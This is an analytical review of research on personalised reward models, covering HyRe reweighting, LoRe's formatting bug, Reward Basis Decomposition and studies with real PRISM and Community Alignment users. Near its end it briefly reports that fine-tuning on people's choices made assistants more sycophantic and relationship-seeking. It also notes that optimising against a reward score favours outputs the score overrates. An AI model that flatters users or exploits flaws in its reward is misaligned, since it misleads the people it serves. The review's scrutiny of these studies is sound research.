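RewardBench groups its comparisons into Chat, Chat Hard (where the worse answer often looks attractive), Safety and Reasoning. Lee, Williams and colleagues added heads to GRM-Gemma2-2B and to an 8B model from the Skywork series. The "Average" column below is the plain mean of the four published category scores, calculated here, and "Overall" is the score the paper reports.

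| Model | Overall | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 88.4 | 88.4 | 93.0 | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 2B, equal weights | 87.1 | 86.7 | 96.4 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 89.8 |
| 2B, 1 label | 86.5 | 85.4 | 92.4 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| 2B, 5 labels | 88.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 90.3 | 93.1 |
| 2B, 10 labels | 89.7 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 74.7 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
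| 2B, oracle weights | 93.1 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 96.7 | 94.9 |
| 8B, original | 94.0 | 93.2 | 94.7 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| 8B, equal weights | 94.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 87.2 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
| 8B, 1 label | 94.3 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| 8B, 5 labels | 94.7 | 93.8 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 97.8 |
| 8B, 10 labels | 95.0 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 89.3 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
| 8B, oracle weights | 97.2 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 98.8 |

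Oracle weights are fitted to the test answers, so they give only an upper bound on the gain from reweighting. In the reported overall scores, they beat equal weights by 6.0 points for the 2B model and 3.2 points for the 8B model. Weights fitted to ten labels beat equal weights by 2.6 and 1.0 points, respectively.

The 8B gains are small but steady, and with ten labels the model scores above the original in every category. The 2B results are more mixed. Adding the heads and training them on UltraFeedback lowered Safety by 4.8 points and Chat Hard by 4.1 before any reweighting, so part of the gain from the labels only recovers those lost points. With ten labels, Safety returns to about its original score, while Chat Hard is still 2.5 points below.

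The 2B model's 3.4-point gain over the original on Chat came from training the heads, not from the labels, because the model already had that gain with equal weights. The changes in the other three categories are −2.5, +0.2 and +2.3, which sum to zero, so the net gain across all four categories is also 3.4 points.

Using the equal-weight ensemble for Chat and the original model for everything else gives an average of 89.3, the same as HyRe with ten labels. That choice relies on hindsight, and ten labels per category wouldn't reliably reveal differences of a few points. Still, a developer who knows the category of every request could use that knowledge in other ways, which the paper doesn't test. The paper also doesn't report results for the original 2B model with the same extra UltraFeedback training and a single head, which would separate the effect of the training from the effect of having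 many heads.

### How five labels came to beat the leaderboard

Lee, Williams and colleagues conclude that one to five labels per data set are enough to beat the best reward models at both sizes. At 2B, though, using one label gives a score of 86.5, below the original model's 88.4, and using five gives 88.5, a lead of 0.1 points.

Even that lead depends on how the scores are averaged. The overall score equals the plain average of the four categories for the original 2B model and six other comparison models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not for the reweighted 2B model. The paper may weight the data sets differently in the reweighted model's rows, which would be reasonable if it did so in every row. On the plain average, HyRe with five labels scores 87.7, which is 0.7 points below the original model, and it needs ten labels to score higher.

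The 8B comparison is more reliable, because the original Skywork score also exceeds its plain average by a similar amount. HyRe with ten labels gains about one point on either calculation. The paper also uses the 8B results to suggest that adaptation could be an alternative to larger models. The 70B model INF-ORM scores 95.1, nearly the same as HyRe's 95.0, but it leads by about a point on the plain average.

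Unlike leaderboard models, HyRe is given labels from each test distribution and told which distribution each test comparison belongs to, so it can use one set of weights for code and another for refusals. Ten labels for each of the 21 subsets in the paper's ablations would total 210 labelled comparisons from the benchmark. The ablations test on separate comparisons, which prevents HyRe from simply memorising answers, but it still has an advantage over leaderboard models, which must handle all the categories with a single scoring function and no examples.

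Comparing HyRe with its own equal-weight ensemble is fairer, since both use the same heads. But the equal-weight ensemble uses no labels, so the result shows that the labels contain useful information, not that HyRe uses them well.

The effect of a single label is unreliable. It lowered the 2B score by 0.6 points in the main RewardBench test but raised accuracy by 0.9 points in the test of random question selection. Part of the difference may come from the choice of subsets, since the two tests start from different equal-weight scores. A user who gives only one label could end up with a worse reward model than before.

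### Where the 20% comes from

According to the revised paper's abstract, HyRe "improves reward model accuracy by 20% across 32 personalization tasks". The abstract of the 2025 workshop version by Lee, Williams and colleagues includes only the RewardBench gains.

The results that match this description are the curves of accuracy against number of labels for the four collections. The discussion of those curves doesn't repeat the 20% figure, and the abstract doesn't specify whether the figure means percentage points, a relative increase or a comparison with a particular baseline.

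On RewardBench, ten labels raise the 2B ensemble's score by 2.6 percentage points from 87.1%, a relative gain of 3%. A gain of 20 percentage points or a 20% relative increase is impossible there, because either would take the score above 100%.

The other collections might need very large gains to make up the difference. PERSONA supplies ten targets, Anthropic HH supplies two, and RewardBench and Elix supply the other 20. Suppose 18 of those 20 are from RewardBench and gain 3 points each. The remaining 14 targets would then have to gain about 42 points each for the average over all 32 to rise by 20 points. If the 20% is relative and the average starts at 75%, they would have to gain about 30 points each. Invented personas might allow large gains, but perhaps not this large.

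The 20% figure may refer to a relative reduction in errors, which fits at least one result. The 2B ensemble's error rate on RewardBench falls from 12.9% with equal weights to 10.3% after reweighting with ten labels, or 20% fewer errors. The match may be a coincidence, because it covers only one of the four collections. Quoting the 20% as a gain in percentage points would be a mistake until somebody reproduces the calculation.

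### Fine-tuning and the price of specialising

In the Anthropic HH comparison described earlier, the model that Lee, Williams and colleagues fine-tuned for helpfulness scored 73.0% on helpfulness and 32.6% on harmlessness, against 68.4% and 51.2% for HyRe. Fine-tuning was 4.6 points better on its target objective. Lee, Williams and colleagues argue for HyRe on the grounds that adapting to one objective retains or slightly improves accuracy on the other. That seems to be true, but HyRe's harmlessness score is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. If adaptation left this score about where it was, the ensemble could barely judge harmlessness beforehand and had little accuracy to lose.

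The fine-tuned model's 32.6% on harmlessness is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and reversing all its choices would give 67.4%. The model has therefore learned to choose against the harmlessness labels, probably because helpfulness labels reward answers that comply, while harmlessness labels often reward answers that decline. For a user who wants compliance, correct personalisation would produce a low harmlessness score.

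For a developer who wants one model that serves both objectives, the natural comparison would be a model fine-tuned on both training sets. Such a model could learn to treat ordinary questions and dangerous requests differently, which one fixed set of head weights can't do directly. A developer who wants separate models can keep the original alongside each fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning doesn't have to erase any abilities, but HyRe takes less compute and storage.

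In the Anthropic HH test, the fine-tuned model had the whole training set and beat HyRe on the target it was tuned for, so the paper is wrong to cite the result as evidence that HyRe beats fine-tuning when labels are scarce. The evidence about scarce labels comes from Camelyon17, a dataset of medical images, where fine-tuning overtook HyRe somewhere between 8 and 32 labelled examples. The crossover could fall elsewhere for reward models. Preference labels are probably noisier than medical diagnoses, which would keep HyRe ahead for longer, but fine-tuning would overtake it sooner for a user whose tastes no head captures. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on preference data, with a fine-tuning method that updates only a few parameters and stops early.

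### Putting the labels in a prompt

A chat model can also use a person's labels without any training, because a developer can paste them into the prompt as examples and ask the model to judge a new comparison. Lee, Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B on two RewardBench data sets about when an assistant should refuse:

| Data set and method | No labels | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Gain from 10 labels |
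|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotAnswer, GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 64.7% | 20.3 points |
| DoNotAnswer, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% | 63.4% | 16.8 points |
| DoNotAnswer, HyRe | 58.6% | 60.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% | 12.7 points |
| Refusals, GPT-4o-mini | 79.4% | 82.7% | 80.5% | 82.2% | 2.8 points |
| Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 72.2% | 10.6 points |
| Refusals, HyRe | 88.9% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 6.3 points |

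HyRe has the highest accuracy in every column, but the last column doesn't support the paper's inference that reweighting makes better use of examples than prompting does. On DoNotAnswer, both chat models gain more from ten labels than HyRe does. HyRe finishes ahead because it starts 12 to 14 points ahead, as one would expect of a trained reward model compared with general chat models that weren't trained to score replies. On Refusals, HyRe gains more than GPT-4o-mini and less than Llama.

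HyRe is more dependable, though. Llama's accuracy on Refusals drops from 82.4% with one example to 72.2% with 10 and 44.4% with 20, then recovers to 79.0% with 40. This swing seems more likely to come from trouble reading the prompt or following the answer format than from a change in what the model infers about the user. GPT-4o-mini is steadier. On DoNotAnswer, it peaks at 68.7% with 20 examples and stays within about two points of that with 40 and 80.

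A test of the update itself would have to give the same examples to a reward model in its prompt, or attach HyRe's heads to a chat model and use that as the judge. The chat models here, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, are also old. Both date from July 2024, and newer models that use long prompts better could change the result.

### Other ways to weight the same heads

The paper also compares HyRe with other ways of combining an ensemble, which removes the differences between backbones:

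| Method | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 | 59.0% |
| Weights based on each model's confidence | 0 | 68.4% |
| Equal weights | 0 | 83.4% |
| Majority vote | 0 | 83.7% |
| GEM | 40 | 84.5% |
| HyRe | 1 | 83.9% |
| HyRe | 5 | 85.7% |
| HyRe | 10 | 86.3% |
| HyRe | 20 | 87.1% |
| HyRe | 40 | 87.7% |
| GEM, oracle weights | Test set | 89.5% |

GEM uses convex optimisation to search for the mixture of heads that best fits the labels. With 40 labels, it gains about one point over equal weights, while HyRe gains 4.3 points. HyRe therefore achieves about 70% of the gain that GEM's oracle makes over equal weights, and GEM achieves about 17%.

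This is the strongest benchmark result for HyRe's update, because GEM also uses labels and the same heads. It fits the earlier argument that searching for a mixture of many heads overfits when there are few labels. The high oracle score confirms that good mixtures exist and that GEM's difficulty is in finding them from few examples.

However, GEM is the only rival in the comparison that uses labels. Lee, Williams and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that the Bayesian update drives the gains, but they don't test GEM with a penalty for moving away from equal weights, which would directly address its overfitting. They also found, in the temperature test covered in the previous section, that very sharp weights do about as well as the default with up to five labels. The choice between sensible rules for turning errors into weights may matter little for users who give only a few labels.

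The "single model" score of 59.0% is hard to use as a baseline. It is far below the original 2B reward model's 88.4% on RewardBench, so it presumably refers to one head from the ensemble rather than a reward model anyone would deploy.

### Labels from two tasks at once

A real user's labels won't come from one tidy category. Someone may label a few mathematical answers and a few replies to sensitive questions, and HyRe will fit one set of weights to all of them. Lee, Williams and colleagues imitated this by mixing labels from Math-PRM, a set of mathematics comparisons, with labels from XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer:

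| Share of labels from mathematics | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 88.3% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| 20% | 96.7% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| 80% | 99.4% | 86.7% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 85.9% |
| 100% | 99.7% | 84.2% |

The HyRe paper reports that the method recovers 97% of the gain when only a tenth of the labels come from the target task. That is correct for mathematics, where a 10% share raises accuracy from 72.6% to 98.9%, out of a possible 99.7%. Recovery is much weaker in the other direction, with XSTest as the target. When a tenth of the labels come from XSTest, accuracy rises from 84.2% to 85.9%, about 40% of the possible gain to 88.3%. An even split recovers about 73%.

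Ruling out the heads that score mathematics badly probably takes only a few labels and barely reduces performance on XSTest. The gain on XSTest is smaller than the gain on mathematics and probably depends on finer distinctions among the heads, which require more labels.

The first row is more worrying for a deployed system, because mathematics accuracy is 27 points lower with labels from XSTest alone than with mathematics labels. A person who labels only sensitive questions would get a reward model that often prefers wrong answers in mathematics. Adding a few comparisons with known correct answers to everyone's adaptation set would be a simple safeguard, and judging by the second row, it could work well.

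### Choosing the best of several summaries

Accuracy on pairs is only useful if the reward model also helps an assistant give better replies. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested whether it does using best-of-N selection, in which a reward model scores several candidate replies and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The candidates were summaries written by language models, and human ratings from OpenAI's Summarize from Feedback data set determined which selections won.

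| Selection method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
| Equal weights | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 labels | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 labels | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 labels | 63.1% |
| HyRe, 16 labels | 63.5% |

With 16 labels, HyRe beats random choice by 13.5 points. Equal weights account for 11.4 of those points, and reweighting adds the other 2.1. Reweighting with a single label again makes the result worse. Results improve steadily from one label to 16, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The paper reports statistically significant differences over more than 4,000 comparisons, but the 0.3-point lead with two labels is only about 12 comparisons out of 4,000.

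The result is modest, but it shows that the accuracy gain on random pairs carried over to selection, which is a harder test for a reward model. Picking the highest score favours any candidate that a head overrates, so the gain could easily have disappeared. The test still measures general summary quality, where most people want roughly the same thing, so it doesn't show how much reweighting would help when users want different summaries. It also only selects among existing summaries. Training an assistant against the reweighted score would be much more likely to produce outputs that the score overrates.

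### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

The general chat models in the RewardBench comparison date from June to September 2024 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an August 2024 version of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The original 2B reward model already scored higher than these three, so beating them isn't evidence that reweighting helps. They were also old by the time the paper's journal version appeared in 2026, so beating them doesn't imply beating current models.

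8B and 70B models score about 95% on RewardBench, which leaves little room for improvement. A one-point gain removes a fifth of the remaining errors, and some of those may be mistakes in the benchmark's answers. The Allen Institute for AI, which built RewardBench, released a harder successor, RewardBench 2, in 2025. Neither version is designed to measure personalisation, since each uses the same correct choices for every user.

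Work on personalised reward models has mostly moved to other tests. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, and describes all three as widely used. All three simulate their users, and in the first two the users care about different qualities of a response. This is an improvement on task categories because the users differ from one another, but researchers decided in advance how they differ. A method whose structure matches those chosen differences has an advantage that it may not keep with real people.

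*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) runs a best-of-N test that chooses among 64 candidate texts for users whose earlier texts are available, and measures how much the chosen candidate's wording overlaps with what the user actually wrote. Its ranker, which needs no labelled comparisons from the user, scored above PAL, PReF and LoRe on all three data sets and about level with VPL, a method that infers a hidden description of each user from their labels. The comparison doesn't include HyRe. The personalised baselines learned from comparisons that the researchers constructed by treating the candidate with more overlap as the preferred one, so the test favours methods that can imitate a person's wording and may miss what the person would choose to read.

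Other recent tests start from choices made by real people. Cai and colleagues use PRISM and a collection of Reddit summaries in which each label has an annotator ID. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* introduces PersonalRewardBench, which groups chatbot interactions from 854 users by person.

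## Whether a few labels predict a real person's choices

Researchers choose the tastes of invented users, so showing that a few labels can fit a reward model to a real person requires predicting choices that person made. Three public data sets, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit TL;DR, allow such tests because they record who gave each label. Eldagla and colleagues ran a carefully controlled test on PRISM and Community Alignment and found that personal reward functions predicted people's choices no better than a single shared function.

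### Who gave the labels

According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 1,500 people from 75 countries took part in the original PRISM study through Prolific, a platform for paid online research. Each participant wrote an opening message, rated replies from up to four chatbots, and continued with the one whose reply they rated highest. On each later turn, they rated two replies from that chatbot. The average participant held about five conversations and gave about 46 ratings.

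Some of the conversations had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject, so people had plenty to disagree about. But in the later turns, participants compared two replies from the same model, and the researchers had told the models to stay under 50 words. Many of those labels are therefore probably choices between replies the participant liked about equally.

Eldagla and colleagues describe Community Alignment as a study of 15,000 participants in five countries. For their main test, they sampled 200 people from those who had labelled at least 50 comparisons in English. Half of the 200 had labelled at least 225 comparisons, over ten times as many as a typical PRISM participant.

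The Reddit TL;DR data set comes from OpenAI's work on summarisation, in which contractors compared summaries of Reddit posts. The contractors all followed the same instructions about what makes a summary good, so the data set is poorly suited to studying personal taste.

### What a fair test has to separate

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 64% of a group's choices, and 67% after fitting weights to each person. The gain may come from tastes that nearly everyone in the data set shares. It counts as personal only if accuracy falls when the personal weights are switched off.

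MRM adjusts shared starting weights by one gradient step, so the equivalent check is to compare its predictions with and without that step. HyRe needs a stricter control than equal weights, because anyone's labels would help rule out heads that are wrong for everyone. One option is to reweight the heads with a stranger's labels instead of the user's. If the stranger's five labels help just as much, the improvement comes from fitting the task rather than the user.

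The test comparisons also have to be new to the model. If a participant rated reply A above B, C and D, A wins three comparisons. A model trained on two of them can get the third right because it has learned to score A highly. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this in Community Alignment by holding out whole conversation turns.

Even a perfect method would score below 100%, because people contradict themselves. If someone picks their preferred reply 85% of the time, no method could predict their choices with more than 85% accuracy, and they would give the same answer to a repeated question about 75% of the time. Eldagla and colleagues don't measure this limit, so it's unclear how much of the gap between 67% and 100% any method could close.

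### An error that gave away the rejected reply

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR, and Cai and colleagues later used the same two sources for MRM. LoRe's published accuracies on human choices are now in doubt, because Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released with the paper.

The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a Python list. The chat template then printed the list literally, so two otherwise identical replies would have looked like this:

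- chosen: Take the early train.
- rejected: ['Take the early train.']

A reward function that penalises square brackets gets almost every such comparison right. This holds for held-out comparisons, which have the same formatting, and for new users, however few labels they have given. A reader could therefore mistake the error for excellent few-shot personalisation.

When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, which only matches the pretrained reward model without fitting to any user. The 98% was already suspicious because it would require people to be almost perfectly consistent in how they judge chatbot replies. The basis functions had also all converged on the same direction, which makes sense if they only needed to detect the brackets in the original formatting.

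The released code also mistakenly loaded a column of numbers from an internal layer instead of the pretrained model's reward head, which was meant to serve as a baseline and as a reference point for the basis. Comparisons with that baseline are therefore meaningless too.

Eldagla and colleagues attribute the higher published accuracies to the formatting error, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. There seems to be no public reply. Any later study that reused the preprocessing would have the same problem, so it is worth checking a study's code before relying on its scores.

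The error is not evidence against low-rank reward functions in general, but the corrected LoRe also did badly on Community Alignment. With five or more basis functions, it scored 3.2 points below the pretrained model. It got 99.5% of its training comparisons right but only 61% of the test comparisons, so it had mostly memorised its training data. With a single basis function, which prevents LoRe from representing differences between people, it nearly matched the pretrained model.

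### Removing the personal part

Reward Basis Decomposition, by Eldagla and colleagues, splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. It memorises much less than LoRe, and on Community Alignment it scored about 67%, compared with 64% for the pretrained model.

Setting every personal deviation to zero changed that accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about whether the minus sign means the personal part helped or hurt. Either way, the difference is indistinguishable from zero, so the entire three-point gain came from the shared function.

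Eldagla and colleagues checked two ways their own set-up could have hidden a personal signal. The penalty might have shrunk the deviations until they had no effect, so the team repeated the test at nine penalty strengths. With no penalty, the personal part contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. People might also have given too few labels, so the team looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons and the 37 with at least 250. The personal part did not improve predictions for either group.

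The test closest to few-shot reweighting used 60 people whom the model had never seen. Eldagla and colleagues learned the basis and the shared weights from the other 140, froze them, and fitted only a personal deviation for each new person:

| Labels from each new person | Shared function only | With personal weights | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
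| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Five labels lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. The spread over three runs is as large as that drop, so the result doesn't establish that five labels do harm, but accuracy did not improve at any of the four label counts. The shared function beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on these 60 people without using any of their labels.

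The shared function seems to hold across different people within a data set, but it didn't carry over to another data set. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted one function to each half of a larger group of 941 people, the first half's function predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own function predicted 67.2%. But a shared function learned from PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below the pretrained model's 63.6%. So some of what looks like common human taste is probably specific to one data set's prompts, kinds of replies and raters.

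Labels grouped by person may still be useful during training. A single direction fitted by ordinary logistic regression scored 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment, while the shared part of Reward Basis Decomposition, also a single direction, scored 63.3% and 70.5%. Perhaps the personal weights absorb individual quirks during training and leave a cleaner shared function, or perhaps the logistic regression's penalty was too weak. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

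An average near zero could hide a few people who benefit. If four of the 200 users had unusual tastes and personal weights raised their accuracy by 10 points each, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the reported margin. These may be the people who need personalisation most. The paper doesn't report how gains and losses vary from person to person, which could reveal such users.

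### Whether the test could have found a personal signal

A finding of no effect means little unless the method can detect one, so Eldagla and colleagues planted personal preferences in real PRISM data and tried to recover them. They chose one direction in the backbone's feature space and removed users' existing preferences along it. They then split the users into two groups and shifted every comparison so that one group preferred replies further along the direction and the other preferred replies further the opposite way.

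The fitted model predicted 54% of held-out choices with no injected signal and 83% with a signal half as large as the typical feature difference between two replies. A single shared function predicted only 57% on the same data, so the gain came from telling the groups apart. About 15 comparisons per person were enough.

The control rules out a broken method, but its signal is very strong. The feature vectors have 4,096 entries, so if the difference between two replies were spread evenly over all directions, its size along any one of them would typically be 1/64 of its total length. The injected signal was half the total length, about 32 times as large. Real feature differences aren't spread evenly, so the true ratio may be smaller, but a preference this strong would be hard to miss. The only other strength the paper reports is eight times stronger, and accuracy was about the same. Testing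 much weaker signals would show how faint a preference the method can detect.

The planted preference was also easy to find because the users formed two groups with exactly opposite preferences. Real preferences may depend on the subject. Someone might want short replies about recipes and long ones about medical worries, for example. A single direction for that person can't capture this unless the features already combine length with subject.

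The features come from a single frozen 8B reward model in the Skywork series. Its developers trained it to produce one general score, so it may have discarded distinctions that matter only to some people. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their result covers one backbone and two data sets, and doesn't rule out preferences that are weaker or that the features encode differently. The result suggests that personal differences in these data are too small, or too well hidden in these features, for a linear method to use.

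### The same people two years later

Kirk and colleagues took a more direct approach by inviting PRISM participants back, two years after that study, to talk to models trained on their own earlier ratings. The 530 people who took part came from 52 countries. Each held four conversations on different topics, typing to four models side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them.

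One model was an ordinary Llama 3.1 assistant. Another had the participant's demographic details in its prompt, either alone or with a summary of their earlier preferences. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned a third on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together. They fine-tuned a fourth on the same ratings but also learned a short prefix for each participant, made of vectors instead of words. Each prefix is a mixture of shared components with weights learned for that person, so it applies the idea of a reward basis inside the assistant itself.

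People preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary assistant and to the one with a personal description. However, the personal prefix gave only marginal gains over training on the pooled ratings. This agrees with the Community Alignment result, although Kirk and colleagues trained an assistant instead of a scorer and had people judge full conversations instead of pairs of existing replies.

The study may understate how well personal data can predict a person's choices. The ratings were two years old, and people's tastes and familiarity with chatbots had probably changed since. They also covered short replies from 2023 models. Fresh labels on current replies might be more predictive.

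Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with simulated participants, using GPT-4o to play each person from that person's PRISM profile. Overall, the simulations ranked the models in roughly the same order as people did. But they were much worse at predicting individual judgements, falling far below the consistency of people's own answers, and they varied less than real users. A personalised reward model depends on these individual differences, so success on invented personas, including the ten that Lee, Williams and colleagues used to test HyRe, is weak evidence of success with people.

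In a survey, participants were also more favourable to systems that ask for preferences than to systems that infer them from demographics or chat history, which is encouraging for methods that begin with a few comparisons. But fine-tuning on people's choices also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in the short term, so a reward model that fits their choices more closely might reward them too.

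### Nine labels in the prompt

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result with real people. Its method, few-shot preference optimisation, puts a person's labelled comparisons in the language model's prompt instead of using heads or user weights. It trains the model on many invented users until the model can answer a new question the way the labels suggest.

In the study, 50 people each labelled nine pairs of answers. For 11 further questions, they chose between an answer personalised with those nine labels and an answer from a model that didn't use them. They preferred the personalised answer 68.2% of the time against the original 3B Llama model, and 72.3% of the time against a version fine-tuned on varied answers from the same training data. Singh and colleagues kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so longer or neater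 text doesn't explain the preference.

It's less clear that the personalised model's gains come from the nine labels. Unlike its two rivals, it had gone through an extra round of preference training, on the choices of invented users, and such training can improve answers for everyone. When Singh and colleagues ran tests on invented users, a model with extra preference training but no personal labels beat the original Llama model 72.4% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the personalised model with eight labels. Most of the advantage over the original model therefore didn't depend on personal labels. If the same held for real people, the extra training alone could account for the whole 68.2%.

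On invented users, the personalised model's win rate also rose with the number of labels, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four to overtake the model that used none. The human study could have shown directly how much a person's own labels add by giving the model another participant's nine labels as a simple control.

The questions may also have made personalisation easier than in PRISM. They asked for things like weekend plans or podcasts, where people want different answers. In the training data, Singh and colleagues generated the answers to each question from different viewpoints, so one answer in a pair might suggest a museum visit and the other a bar crawl. Two PRISM replies from the same chatbot may not differ in ways that people with different tastes would disagree about, in which case a few labels can't reveal a user's taste.

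Singh and colleagues also report a result on PRISM that seems to contradict the findings of Eldagla and colleagues. Their method predicted 82.8% of the choices of people it hadn't trained on, compared with 61.7% for a model without personal labels. That 61.7% is close to the 63.3% that the shared function scored on PRISM, so the results differ in how much a person's own labels add, which is 21 points for Singh and colleagues and nothing for Eldagla and colleagues.

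A language model that reads whole labelled comparisons in its prompt could pick up preferences that depend on the subject, which a linear function of frozen features would miss. But the labels could also accidentally reveal test answers. If the prompt includes a comparison that reply A won, and the test pairs A with another reply from the same turn, the model only has to recognise A. A comparison from a later turn can also reveal the answer, because its conversation history contains the reply the person chose earlier.

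Singh and colleagues describe the PRISM experiment in a short appendix passage, without explaining how they separated the labels in the prompt from the test comparisons or how many labels each person supplied. There is no evidence of a leak, but a 21-point gain on these data is surprising enough to need a replication that holds out entire conversations.

### A benchmark with one question per user

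*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested many current reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of points the user wanted an answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that follows the list and one that avoids it, and a reward model succeeds if it ranks the first higher.

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it could see the user's list. The gap mostly measures missing information, because the models in the main test saw only the question and the answers, and could hardly have inferred the user's preferences from those. Ma and colleagues instead take the gap as a measure of how badly current reward models handle personal preferences.

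Their 60–75% accuracy without that information partly reflects differences in general quality between the answers. Human raters gave the rejected answers between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the chosen ones 4.9 or more. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. The answers in each pair differ most in how well they cover the user's list, but a model without information about the user can still use these other differences.

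The main problem for reweighting is that each user here has only one comparison. A method like HyRe or LoRe needs several labelled comparisons from a person to adapt to, and more from the same person as a test. With none to adapt to, HyRe would have no errors to count and would leave all its heads at equal weight. Ma and colleagues did include PAL, which normally learns mixing weights from each user's labels, but they had to use a network that predicts the weights from the text of the user's earlier posts instead. With the same 8B backbone, this version scored between 49% and 51% without the posts in its input and between 52% and 57% with them. These scores don't show how well PAL works when it learns from a user's labels.

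## Conditions under which reweighting fails

The tests on real people suggest that personal weights often add little, but they don't show why. Reweighting can fail because the heads can't express what a user wants, or because the labels misrepresent it. Researchers have measured some of these failures. Others follow from how the method works, but nobody has yet shown how much they matter in practice.

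### When no weighting fits the user

Suppose two heads both score reply A above reply B, one by 2 points and the other by 0.5. If the first head has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the weighted difference is

2w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 1.5w

Reweighting can't fit a user who prefers response B when both heads score response A higher. Here, A's weighted score exceeds B's by between 0.5 and 2 for every allowed w, so no weighting can prefer B. Each label from this user counts as an error for both heads, so even fifty labels would leave the weights unchanged.

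Coverage can also fail when the heads disagree. Suppose the first head favours A by 3 points on one comparison and B by 1 point on another, while the second head favours B by 1 point on the first comparison and A by 3 points on the second. Let w be the weight on the first head and 1 − w the weight on the second. Fitting a user who prefers B both times requires 3w − (1 − w) < 0, so w < ¼, and −w + 3(1 − w) < 0, so w > ¾. No mixture can therefore predict both labels, even though each label is predicted correctly by one of the heads.

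HyRe gives no warning when its heads fit a user poorly, because dividing the weights by their sum removes information about how well the heads did overall. A developer can get a rough warning from the labels already collected by counting the best head's errors. If 100 independent heads guessed at random on 20 labels, the best would typically get four or five wrong, so a best head that makes that many errors is no evidence that the heads fit the user. A high error count also doesn't show whether the user has unusual tastes or answers carelessly.

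The Anthropic HH results may include a coverage failure. When Lee, Williams and colleagues reweighted their ensemble with harmlessness labels, its accuracy on harmlessness rose from 50.9% to 57.7%, but a model fine-tuned on harmlessness reached 73.3%. The ensemble may lack heads that predict harmlessness well, or there may have been too few labels to find them. Oracle weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them for this test.

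### The tests on WILDS

WILDS is a collection of data sets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. Lee, Williams and colleagues tried HyRe on five of them:

| Data set | Task | Measure | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Finding tumours in tissue images | Accuracy | 71.5% | 75.2% |
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | 58.1% | 58.1% |
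| Amazon | Predicting star ratings from reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| FMoW | Classifying land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| iWildCam | Identifying animals in camera-trap photos | Macro F1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

The gain from reweighting on Camelyon17 is uncertain, since the reported spreads are 3.4 and 5.3 points. Reweighting had essentially no effect on the other four datasets, although the equal-weight ensemble scored slightly higher than an ordinary single model on each.

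Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that the four shifts are structural rather than differences of preference, so the heads may not cover the right answer. This explanation fits the results poorly. Camelyon17 also has a structural shift, because its test images come from a different hospital, but it is the only data set where reweighting seemed to help. The Amazon shift, one of the four, is the closest of the five to a difference between people, because its test reviews come from reviewers who were absent from the training data and who may give different star ratings for the same opinion.

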